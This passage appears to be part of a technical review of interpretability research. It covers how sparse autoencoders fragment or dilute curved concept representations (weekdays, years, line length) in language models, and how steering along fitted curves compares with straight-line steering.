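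They first centred each shape and scaled it to the same typical size, because otherwise the loss would have depended mostly on the largest shapes. This also made the six circles, which started with radii from 0.5 to 3, identical except for their orientation. The same happened to the spheres, the disks and the segments. All points on a circle or sphere are the same distance from its centre, which is the condition under which Michaud and colleagues' SAEs tiled.

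The dictionary had more than enough features to capture all 48 manifolds compactly. Their embedding dimensions add up to 126. With positive activations, each manifold needs one extra feature, which brings the total to 174, about a third of the 512 available.

### The restricted R² score

To test for compact capture, Bhalla and colleagues asked how well a small group of features could reconstruct one manifold by itself. For each manifold, they took these steps:

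1. Encode the test points in which the manifold is present, and look up its true contribution to each of them.
2. Find the dictionary direction that accounts for the most variance in these contributions, subtract what it accounts for, and repeat until there are n directions.
3. Set all other features in the SAE's codes to zero, and decode what is left.
4. Compare the result with the true contributions.

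The score is

restricted R² = 1 − (squared error) / (squared distance of the contributions from their mean)

A score near 1 when n equals the manifold's embedding dimension k indicates compact capture. The researchers tried values of n from k − 2 to k + 2. Every test point also contains three other manifolds, so the score also drops if the chosen features respond to those.

The table shows the score for the earlier circle of radius 1, where k is 2 and no other manifolds are present. The capture row uses the sparser version of that example, in which at most two of the three features are active.

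| Code for the circle | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture, three features | 0.46 | 1 | – | – |
| Shattering, eight features | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Dilution, eight features | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

Even the capture example scores badly at n = 2, because positive activations require a third feature. Its score then jumps to 1, while the other two rise slowly. So the score confirms capture well if n is slightly larger than k.

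It is less reliable for counting the features a tiled manifold uses. In both eight-feature examples, the second step picks two directions at right angles, which together account for the whole circle, so the procedure has no basis for choosing a third. (The table assumes that the next two choices are the directions opposite the first two.) In a real dictionary, the procedure could go on to pick features that have little to do with the manifold, making the manifold seem to need more features than it does.

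### Two answers for the best budget

Bhalla and colleagues report that the SAEs passed through three regimes as the budget grew. At the lowest budgets, unrelated manifolds shared features. At intermediate budgets, a compact group of features covered each manifold. At the highest budgets, the SAEs showed dilution, with many redundant features firing on each point.

The paper gives two different ranges for the middle regime. In the main figure, the restricted R² peaks at about four active features and falls on either side. In an appendix figure showing the couplings between features, the features separate most cleanly into one group per manifold at budgets of about 8 to 16 active features. The two figures measure different things, but the paper doesn't explain why the ranges differ.

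Simple arithmetic supports the higher range. The manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so capturing the four that are present takes 10 or 11 active features. A budget of four leaves an average of one active feature per manifold, which can follow a circle only by tiling, with a different feature active on each arc. Capture therefore seems unlikely to be best at a budget of four, at least for shapes that need two or more dimensions.

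The evidence for the low-budget regime is also thin if the peak is at four, because three was the only lower budget tested. Three active features can't cover four manifolds unless some are shared, so the sharing isn't surprising, and it also isn't strict shattering.

The test could even have missed strict shattering. The researchers counted a feature only if it fired on at least 10% of a manifold's points. If an SAE cut a circle into 12 equal arcs with no overlap, each feature would fire on about 8% of the points, and the count would be zero.

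### The same test on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text: the original L1 version, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 features. Designs with a budget of active features used 64, 128 or 256.

They analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Of the 25 SAEs, 16 pass, according to the values they list. The other nine explain at least 84%, so the cutoff probably makes little difference. But training may not have run long enough. With a budget of 128, the larger TopK dictionary explained 84.8% of the variance and the smaller one 86.1%, although a larger dictionary can in principle do at least as well.

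The researchers then repeated the restricted R² test on weekdays, colors, years and the other concepts for which they had found curves. The explained variance rose as they allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was much larger than the manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that none of these autoencoder designs gives a concept its own compact group of features.

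This result is harder to interpret than the artificial test, where the target was the manifold's own contribution, because nobody knows a concept's true contribution to a real activation vector. For example, the weekday vectors also vary with the time of day mentioned in each prompt, so some of the extra features may represent times rather than days. Real embedding dimensions are also uncertain. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that a cycle of months or weekdays bends well out of its plane, so a compact group might need four or six features rather than two or three. If the usual group has about ten times as many features as the embedding dimension, neither problem seems large enough to account for the excess, but the published curve is an average over manifolds and designs, so some concepts could have come closer to compact capture.

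A late plateau rules out capture but doesn't distinguish shattering from dilution. In these SAEs, several features cover the same region of a manifold, and the couplings within a group are a mix of positive and negative, so the manifolds are diluted rather than strictly shattered.

### Tuning curves for years

To see the overlap, Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience that shows how strongly one unit responds at each value of a quantity. When the quantity was the year, they used 199 prompts of the form "The date is …" and plotted the ten most relevant features in each SAE.

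Most SAEs learned some features for the last digit of the year and others that carry information about the decade. The year 1984 would then activate a feature for years ending in 4 and another for the 1980s. About 30 such features could identify all 199 years.

Only the decade features fit the paper's description of features like these as detectors for local regions of a manifold. A feature for the last digit fires at regular intervals along the entire curve, and it may be responding to the last token rather than the year. Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1984" becomes "198" and "4", and the researchers recorded the vector at the last token. A feature for the token "4" would produce the same tuning curve.

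A reader could make sense of these pieces. Labels such as "numbers ending in 4" and "the 1980s" would be accurate and plainly related, and together they give the exact year. But the reader could not tell from such labels that the model places 1989 next to 1990, because those years share neither a last digit nor a decade.

### Maps of the weekdays

For weekdays, the researchers drew each feature's receptive field, the region of activation space where it responds. They sampled points from the three-dimensional space that best contains the weekday vectors, encoded each point with an SAE, and colored it by its most active feature. Each weekday had its own region. TopK features divided the space by angle, while L1 features divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' theory predicts.

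These maps would look much the same under strict shattering or dilution, because coloring each point by its single strongest feature always divides the space into separate patches, however much the features overlap.

### Different features, same geometry

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another using optimal transport, a method that finds the closest overall matching between two sets of items. The features' directions matched poorly between SAEs, and their activations on random text matched only slightly better. But their activations on a particular manifold matched strongly. The researchers infer that different SAEs represent the same shape using different individual features.

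This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features point in different directions in each run but span much the same subspace. It also supports the view that the joint code, meaning the activations of all the features together, preserves the geometry. Accurate reconstruction already guarantees this, but the comparison also indicates that different SAEs arrange the code for a manifold in similar ways.

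The structure that survives may be hard to interpret. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) says it is unclear whether SAEs recover how a model combines its features or introduce combinations that the model does not have. Two features that often fire together might reflect one curved concept, or the pattern might only be an artifact of that SAE.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), a paper from outside Goodfire, studies four ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of a line of Python code, the position of a cell in a table, and the size of a number, measured by its digit count. It uses public Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 features for two Gemma 2 models.

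For each quantity, they took the 20 features whose average activation varied most with its value. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its average over all values. A monotonic feature only rises or only falls.

| Quantity | Values | Selective, 2B model | Selective, 9B model | Monotonic, 2B model | Monotonic, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
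| Indentation | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of number | 9 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Bassi and Tomar consider bracket depth the clearest case. One feature detects depth zero, another activates more strongly as depth increases, and others peak at particular depths. The features for indentation and table rows mostly detect the edge, such as the first row or an unindented line. The tuning curves for number size are erratic.

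The counts are hard to compare across quantities because the threshold for selectivity depends on the number of values. With six levels of indentation, a feature's peak must exceed half of its total over all levels, while with 15 table rows it only has to exceed a fifth. This may explain some of the apparent difference between brackets and indentation.

The bracket manifold also has less structure than the word "manifold" suggests. The average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth zero is clearly separate. A linear probe predicted depth almost perfectly on its training data but was right only 53 to 57% of the time on new data.

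The model's average vectors for the size of a number show no clear order, so the activations may not contain a curve for an SAE to preserve. The SAE's many features selective for number size are in no order either. This looks like the worst case of shattering, but it may only reflect the lack of order in the activations.

### Do the pieces look unrelated?

Goodfire claimed that SAEs break manifolds into "apparently-unrelated" pieces. Whether the pieces seem unrelated depends on the features' labels as well as on the features themselves.

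Most of the labels on Goodfire's rhyme manifold mention the letters "or", and 11 of these describe the start of a word, as in tokens starting with "Mor", "Por" or "Dor". Rhyme depends on how a word ends, but a token is often only a fragment of a word, and the fragments "Mor", "Por" and "Dor" rhyme with "door". The labels describe the words in which the fragments occur, not how the fragments sound. None of the labels mentions rhyme, though one, for names containing "tor" or "kor", mentions a syllable.

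The labels also cover the manifold unevenly. Besides the labels with "or", one covers words beginning with "Marg", which is closer to "car" than to "door", but none resembles "wire", which is at the far end. The other five labels concern human ancestors, the parties in legal opinions, XML tags, triangles, and sentences that introduce an experiment. Those labels may be wrong, or their features may contribute very little. Goodfire doesn't say how much each feature adds to the reconstruction or which features fire together, so its list can't show whether the manifold is strictly shattered or diluted.

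The two temperature labels in Goodfire's later post, for cold weather and extreme heat, are much easier to connect, and a reader could even put them in order. (Goodfire quotes only these two, though, against all 23 for rhyme. Features for mild weather may have vaguer labels.)

A likely reason for the difference is that texts often discuss temperature but rarely discuss rhyme. When the top examples for a feature describe cold weather, a language model can label the feature accordingly. Rhymes occur in texts on any subject, so the top examples for one rhyme feature share a fragment of spelling and perhaps a topic, and nothing in them suggests a label about sound. If this is right, labels should hide the connection mostly for concepts that texts rarely discuss, such as rhyme or position on a page, and much less for dates, colors and weather. Two examples chosen by one company are not enough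 to establish this, but the next case fits it.

### How features exposed the line-length counter

Few texts mention how many characters have appeared since the last line break. When Gurnee and colleagues began studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, they found dozens of features that were "vaguely about newlines" and could not tell them apart by looking at their top examples. They then removed the line breaks from ordinary prose, rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's activation at each character count. This showed them the ten features that each respond to part of the range of character counts and together cover it.

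These features were essential to working out the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and patching without them and made little progress, because they didn't know what to look for. For instance, they hadn't thought to separate the current character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to hold the line width only at newline tokens.

The researchers drew an attribution graph, which traces how features raise or lower one another's activation on a single prompt. In the prompt, lines were about 50 characters long, the current line had reached 42, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Features for the current count and for the width of the previous line together activated features for the distance to the limit. Those distance features and a feature for the planned word "aluminum" then activated a feature that predicts a line break.

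The researchers next looked at how the model computes the distance. The two features that most influenced the attention heads involved were one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and one for a current count of 35 to 50. Several count features were usually active at once, at different strengths, so the researchers suspected that they were pieces of a curve.

The curve allows a simpler description of the computation. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head alone can't determine how many characters remain, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 remaining. Several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity.

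The researchers checked the result by removing the six-dimensional space that contains the count. The model's predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break.

In a study that appeared in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues used the word "shatter" before Goodfire did. They wrote that features "shatter the model into many pieces", and that a description that stops there is true but needlessly complicated, a problem they called a "complexity tax". They still considered that description an achievement, because dictionary learning can find it automatically, and they used the features to reach a simpler one.

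Each of the counter's ten features overlaps mainly with its neighbours, so the group is much closer to strict shattering than the diluted groups in Llama. A person can put these ten features in order, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' view that diluted groups are harder to interpret.

The tiles also hardly changed when Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. If larger dictionaries cut the curve more finely, as Michaud and colleagues feared for some manifolds, the features should have become narrower. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the tiles a natural starting point. A circle has no such point, so its tiles could end up in a different position in every run. Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting of another kind, in which three features cover roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters. One fires for lines of any width, one responds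 more to wide lines, and one responds more to counts close to the limit.

Features seem to tile a curve neatly only when the model has learned the quantity well. In T-Tech's tests, Gemma 2 9B put 78% of line breaks in the right place, and its features reproduced the curve closely. The GPT-2 models placed only 12 to 20% correctly, and the GPT-2 features that T-Tech examined had messier tuning curves and left larger gaps in the reconstruction.

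### The comparison with place cells

Gurnee and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues, and Bassi and Tomar all compare such features to place cells, neurons in the brain's hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. These areas overlap, and only the pattern of activity across many cells gives the animal's location. Neuroscientists call this a population code.

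In Gurnee and colleagues' study, the features for higher counts cover wider ranges, much as human and animal perception of number gets coarser as numbers grow. The features for the distance to the end of a line resemble boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

Place cells in the brain represent space well even though each covers only one patch, so a dictionary that tiles a manifold in the same way hasn't necessarily failed. It would be a mistake, though, to interpret each of its features without the others. Researchers recognize a place cell by recording it while they track where the animal is. A list of the moments when the cell fired most strongly would be far less helpful without the animal's position, and automatic labels rely on something close to such a list. Researchers can instead vary a known quantity and plot the response, as Gurnee and colleagues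 did with the wrapped text. The known quantity then serves the same purpose as the animal's position.

Unlike place cells, which are part of the animal's brain, SAE features belong to a separate network trained to be sparse, so their tiling doesn't show that the language model itself tiles the quantity. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence because they are part of the model. Each head that detects the end of a line responds most strongly at a different number of remaining characters, and the heads' ranges overlap, so at least for line breaks, the tiling isn't only a product of the dictionary. Some neurons in image models divide up the angles of curves in a similar way.

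### Limits of the Llama result

The dilution finding comes from one layer of one model, and Zaher and colleagues give a reason to expect differences between layers. A combination of k features lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions, so the more sharply the activations curve away from such a space, the more error remains, and curvature varies from layer to layer. The studies of line breaks and brackets found tiling in other models and layers, but they didn't measure the restricted R² or the couplings between features, so they can't show whether dilution is typical.

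Bhalla and colleagues also chose concepts that vary continuously, and for several of them wrote sentence templates in which little else changes. Sentences like "The hex code … is for the color" are rare in the ordinary text the SAEs were trained on. Nobody has checked whether an SAE spreads a color over more or fewer features in such a sentence than in a description of a sunset.

Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, which is developing alternatives to SAEs. The company wrote in a post of May 21, 2026 that it had new architectures "in the works". A month later, Thomas Fel, who co-led the Llama study, and his colleagues published one called the block-sparse featurizer. The researchers therefore have some interest in showing that ordinary SAEs handle curves badly, but they released their code, so others can repeat the test on another layer or model. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*,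 which Fel also co-wrote, goes against Goodfire's emphasis on curves. It found that a Qwen model compares numbers mostly along straight lines, including when it has to compare three numbers.

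## What curvature does to steering

The steering methods described so far move the activation vector in a straight line. If a concept's vectors lie on a curve, that line soon leaves the curve.

### The chord and the arc

On a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, the straight line from (1, 0) to the opposite point, (−1, 0), passes through the centre, (0, 0), halfway along. The centre is equally far from every point on the circle, and no natural activation lies there. A path along the arc passes through (0, 1) or (0, −1) instead and stays on the circle.

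Monday and Thursday are nearly opposite each other on the weekday circle from earlier, where no two days are exactly opposite. The table shows both paths between Monday and Thursday.

| Share of the way | Straight path | Distance from centre | Path along the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0), Monday |
| 1/3 | (0.37, 0.14) | 0.39 | (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday |
| 1/2 | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.22 | (0.22, 0.97) |
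| 2/3 | (−0.27, 0.29) | 0.39 | (−0.22, 0.97), Wednesday |
| 1 | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1 | (−0.90, 0.43), Thursday |

If two points on a circle of radius 1 are an angle θ apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(θ/2) from the centre. That distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days of the week and 0.62 for days two apart, so short steps do little harm.

A flat circle explains only some of what can go wrong with steering. The straight path passes through the same directions as the arc, in the same order, so a model that scored each day with a dot product would still rank Tuesday and Wednesday highest at the midpoint. But the scores would be only 22% as large as at the arc's midpoint, so the prediction would be much less certain and unrelated words could score higher than the days.

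The model can jump straight from Monday to Thursday only if the loop bends out of its plane, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts. Suppose the dot product of two days' vectors is 1 for the same day and halves with each day of separation. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would then have a dot product of 0.56 with each of those two days, but only 0.38 with Tuesday and Wednesday. The model would rank Monday highest for the first half of the path and Thursday highest for the second, and would never rank Tuesday or Wednesday highest.

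SAE steering usually follows a different straight line, because it adds a direction without removing the existing one. Adding the Thursday direction to Monday at strength 1 gives (0.10, 0.43). At strength 5 it gives (−3.50, 2.17), which points almost at Thursday but is four times as long as any vector on the circle. Switching off a Monday feature while switching on a Thursday feature would avoid this and land on Thursday without following the arc.

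### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each task, the researchers fitted one curve to the activations and another to the outputs:

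1. They recorded the layer-28 vector at the last token of each question and kept its top 64 principal components.
2. They averaged the vectors of all questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each weekday, month, letter or age.
3. They drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve, exactly through these points. It was a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.
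4. They did the same for the outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other words. They first took the square root of each probability, so that ordinary distance became a sensible measure of how much two outputs differ.

They then moved from one average to another in 50 steps, put each vector into the model, and recorded its output. At each step they measured how far the output was from the output curve by

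−ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

where p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on the curve. This is zero if the two match. The departures in the table are totals over the 50 steps, averaged over up to 50 pairs of values. The correlations show how well distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, match distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight |
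|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made it jump between values that aren't neighbours, an effect the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words together had more probability than any single value of the concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* lets readers try both paths for weekdays.

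Straight steering departs almost three times as far from natural outputs as steering along the curve, but the effect is small for much of a weekday path. Its total departure of 0.93 over 50 steps means that the steered output and the nearest natural one overlap by 98% on average, compared with 99% along the curve. Most of the departure probably occurs in a short stretch near the middle. For ages the gap is wider, with an overlap of 76% for straight steering and 90% along the curve.

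Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activation vectors that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, the fit to the curve had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

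The only baseline was steering along a straight line between two averages, so the experiment doesn't show how SAE steering would have done on these tasks.

One weakness of the comparison with straight lines is that the two methods overwrote different parts of the activation vector. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's vector, while straight steering replaced the whole vector. Some of the stray words may come from that difference rather than from the line's shape. Using a straight line within the same 64 components would have made the comparison fairer.

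The second is that the spline is built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would be surprising if the model didn't output those days along the way. A chain of short straight steps through the same averages, like those in the sweeps by Bhalla and colleagues, might do nearly as well.

Both paths in Wurgaft and colleagues' work also end at the average for the target value, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Friday" can go directly to Friday's average. A curve is useful for reaching values in between, especially values with no examples of their own.

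The advantage extends to surfaces. In another test, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk across it. They then fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Steering along the sheet moved the model's predictions along either axis of the grid with little change along the other, while steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump.

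### The mountain car

The clearest pictures of the problem come from a much smaller model. In mountain car, a classic test for learning programs, a car in a valley has to build up speed to get over a hill. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and a push to the left or right. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and the car's positions form a curve in that 64-dimensional space.

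Researchers moved the encoder's vector between two car positions, −0.4 and 0.4, in 20 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, it blurred or seemed to be in several places, then jumped to the end. Goodfire describes "voids" in activation space that the model can't handle. Some straight lines also cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the unrelated position represented there.

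This can happen because the curve folds back on itself. The wall at −1.2 and the goal near 0.4 are at opposite ends of the track, but the vectors for their frames are close together. Straight-line distances between activations therefore had almost no correlation (0.06) with distances along the output curve, whereas distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with them.

Those two correlations are weaker evidence than the blurred frames, which the model's own decoder produced. The researchers calculated the "output" in this test from how close an encoder vector was to the average vector for each position, so both curves come from the same activations.

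### Steering a model's estimate of an average

A straight push can also change something the user meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one nearly matched that distribution. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of the distribution a belief. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activation vectors lay on a curve.

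They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by pushing it straight towards the average vector for 700. The mean of its predictions moved as intended, but the predictions also became much more spread out. A spline through the averages for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the bell curves for 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, because

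√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224

Natural activations can also produce a wide spread. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model quickly adjusted its predicted mean, but its predictions were unusually uncertain for the next 300 tokens or so. Straight steering left the curve of activations for a standard deviation of 100, but may have entered a region that the model uses when it is uncertain.

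Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognize each mean, and steered using the probes' directions. Steering in a single direction, from the probe for 300 to the probe for 700, again widened the spread of the predictions. Steering along a path through the probes for the means in between kept the spread steady, but only from about 300 to 500.

A researcher outside Goodfire repeated these experiments and found the same contrast between straight and curved steering. The main discrepancy was that predicting a probe from its neighbours was much less accurate than in the original, even with Sarfati and colleagues' own code.

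### Does fragmentation explain weak SAE steering?

If SAEs break concepts into pieces, steering with one feature might be weak because it moves only one piece, and steering with the others as well should help. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that steering a set of features together reveals effects that steering one feature misses, because the others compensate. But those features are nearly at right angles to one another, unlike neighbouring pieces of a finely tiled curve.

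*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reports a larger test. The usual way to steer with many features is to score each one by how differently it behaves on good and bad examples, then use the top k, where k is at least 100. The new method starts from the highest-ranked features and fills the rest of the k places with features whose directions are similar to theirs, giving less weight to the less similar ones. The test therefore compares two sets of features, rather than a set with a single feature.

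The researchers tried this with four scoring rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The tasks were to make text more positive, make it less toxic, and make the model rely on a passage over what it learned in training. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average). Many of the gains are small relative to the variation between runs, and the researchers count a gain as significant at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

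A control test suggests that the similarity of the added features matters. On the toxicity task, adding similar neighbours did 2 to 6 points better than adding random features from the same pool, and 3 to 6 points better than using the highest-ranked features alone. The size of these gains is uncertain because the baseline scores don't match those in the main results for the same model and task.

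The neighbours are also probably not pieces of a curve. A feature for anger has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with its neighbour for profanity, whereas adjacent features would have a similarity of 0.71 if eight of them were evenly spaced around a circle. Other pairs are more similar but look unrelated, such as a feature for values in relationships and one for programming errors (0.44). The study is therefore evidence that combining related features helps modestly, but it provides little evidence about curvature.

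In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) raised the steering strength in stages until the model's refusals of sensitive requests increased by ten percentage points. Features with many similar neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. This goes against the simplest version of the explanation, in which such features should be hard to steer with because a concept's pieces are weak on their own.

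The likely reason is that neighbouring features overlap. Adding α times a feature's direction also changes the reading along a neighbour by αc, where c is their cosine similarity. If the neighbour promotes the same behaviour, steering with one feature also promotes that behaviour through the other. Overlap may therefore be less of a problem for steering than for labelling. However, Khan and colleagues tested only refusals. Crowding helped to rank features but did not predict how strongly each one had to be steered, and it predicted nothing at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model.

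Better feature selection also improves SAE steering without any change in geometry. Arad and colleagues' filter and Jørgensen and Hansen's supervised labels both raised scores while still steering with one straight direction at a time. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 steered far better than SAE features, but it also uses a single direction, so straightness cannot explain most of that gap. Fragmentation cannot either, because the difference in means, which no SAE has split, did only somewhat better than SAE features.

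Many steering targets also have no obvious continuum. A text can be more or less about baseball, but baseball has no sequence of intermediate values like the days between Monday and Thursday. A straight direction may be enough for such a topic, and Goodfire agrees that straight steering works well where the geometry is linear. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether refusal, flattery and persuasion have a geometry that can guide steering.

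Curvature is a better explanation for poor steering when the target is a particular date, temperature or age, especially one between two known values. One could test this directly by steering the same continuous concept in the same model with one SAE feature, with the whole group of features that covers it, and along a fitted curve. If fragmentation is the problem, steering with the whole group should work nearly as well as steering along the curve.

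### What it costs to follow a curve

A fitted curve takes far more preparation than a labeled SAE feature or a difference in means. The user has to know which concept to steer, collect labeled examples along its whole range, choose a layer, and decide whether the curve is open or closed. Wurgaft and colleagues used 909 questions to compute 91 averages for the age curve. They also needed to know the order of the letters and ages, but they could read the order of the weekdays and months from the angles in a plot.

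The fitted curve may not work in other contexts. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two shifts to predict the vectors for other combinations. The predictions failed, so the right path for changing the mean probably depends on the standard deviation. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only the next token in short, repetitive questions. Nobody has shown that the same curves would steer a whole paragraph of ordinary text.

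Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, reduce the labelling needed. They train a small network to place activations close together if they lead to similar outputs, then steer along paths that are short by that measure. They need a list of the concept's words, such as the seven weekdays, but don't have to label each prompt or decide whether the curve closes.

On the same four tasks, their method ended the path with 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability on the target answer as the better of straight and spline steering. Its outputs along the way were more natural than the baselines' for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Someone still has to choose the concept first, whereas block-sparse featurizers are designed to find such groups of directions without a concept being specified. Researchers have already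 used these featurizers to steer image generation.

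## Recovering the whole shape: grouping features, or training in blocks

Researchers can find curved concepts without choosing them in advance, either by sorting a trained SAE's features into groups or by training a different kind of dictionary whose directions are grouped from the start.

### Sorting features after training

Bhalla and colleagues group features by how they fire together, in four steps:

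1. Encode many activation vectors, and record only which features fired on each.
2. Fit the Ising model described earlier to these patterns, which gives a coupling for each pair of features.
3. Treat the couplings as links in a network, ignoring their signs, and divide the network into tightly linked communities with a standard algorithm.
4. Run a principal component analysis on each community's codes, and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components.

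An exact fit would require summing over every possible firing pattern, so they fit each feature's state given the states of all the others, with a penalty that limits the number of couplings. Ignoring the signs in step 3 lets the method find both captured and strictly shattered manifolds. The last step removes communities that have no low-dimensional shape.

Grouping features with similar directions is simpler, but it can miss features that belong to the same shape. Two features that together capture a circle can be at right angles, and so can two tiles a quarter of a circle apart. Their cosine similarity is then zero, the same as for unrelated features. Similarity can still work when the tiles are close enough that each is similar to the next, and Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles in GPT-2 this way.

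Bhalla and colleagues compared five grouping measures on nine features from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colors, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, while the similarity of directions and the correlation between activations did not. The comparison doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, because nine features from three very different subjects are an easy test, and the couplings worked only about as well as the probability that one feature fires given that another does.

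They then ran the full procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 19 of the same model. The procedure found groups for temperature, colors and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had studied. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise measurements are in scientific text. The paper doesn't report how many groups the procedure returned or what share of them made sense, so it is hard to judge how much sorting a user would still have to do.

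Once a group of features is known, projecting the original activation vectors onto the space spanned by the features' directions shows the group's shape more faithfully than the features' own activations do.

Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure "a workaround, not a solution". The SAEs they studied are diluted, and features that respond to more than one thing blur the groups further. Goodfire also doubts that sorting SAE directions afterwards is the most efficient approach. Jerpelea and Ananthram had little success with similar coupling analyses on their own SAEs for vision models.

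### How a block-sparse featurizer works

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues proposed the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which applies group sparsity, an older idea from statistics, to a model's activations. A BSF divides its dictionary into blocks of b directions each. The code for each block is b numbers, which can be negative, and the whole block is either on or off. The reconstruction is a sum of directions multiplied by numbers, as in an SAE.

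The simplest versions compute the length of each block's code and keep the k blocks with the longest codes. Suppose one block holds the two axes of the weekday circle and another holds two unrelated directions. For a text about Tuesday, the codes might be (0.62, 0.78) and (0.3, −0.1), with lengths of about 1 and 0.32. With k = 1, the BSF keeps both numbers of the weekday block and drops the other block. For Sunday, the weekday code would be (0.62, −0.78), which has the same length. The length shows how strongly the text involves a weekday, and the position on the circle shows which one. A TopK SAE with the same four directions and a budget of one would keep only the 0.78 for Tuesday and lose the 0.62.

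Fel and colleagues built three versions:

- The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the k longest, but the directions within each block have length 1 and are at right angles, and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned number.
- The Group Lasso BSF shortens every block by a learned threshold and switches off any block shorter than that. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. The loss also includes a penalty on the lengths.

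None of them uses a ReLU, which would limit a block to positive activations, so two directions could no longer cover a circle. A ReLU would also make the result depend on which pair of axes the block learned. Rotating the axes doesn't change the length of a code, so the individual coordinates in a block have no special meaning. To display a block, Fel and colleagues take the principal components of its contribution to the reconstruction.

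They derive this kind of sparsity from the additive mixture of manifolds. They assume that each concept is usually absent and, when present, is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball in its own b-dimensional space. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code is the one that minimizes

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × number of active blocks

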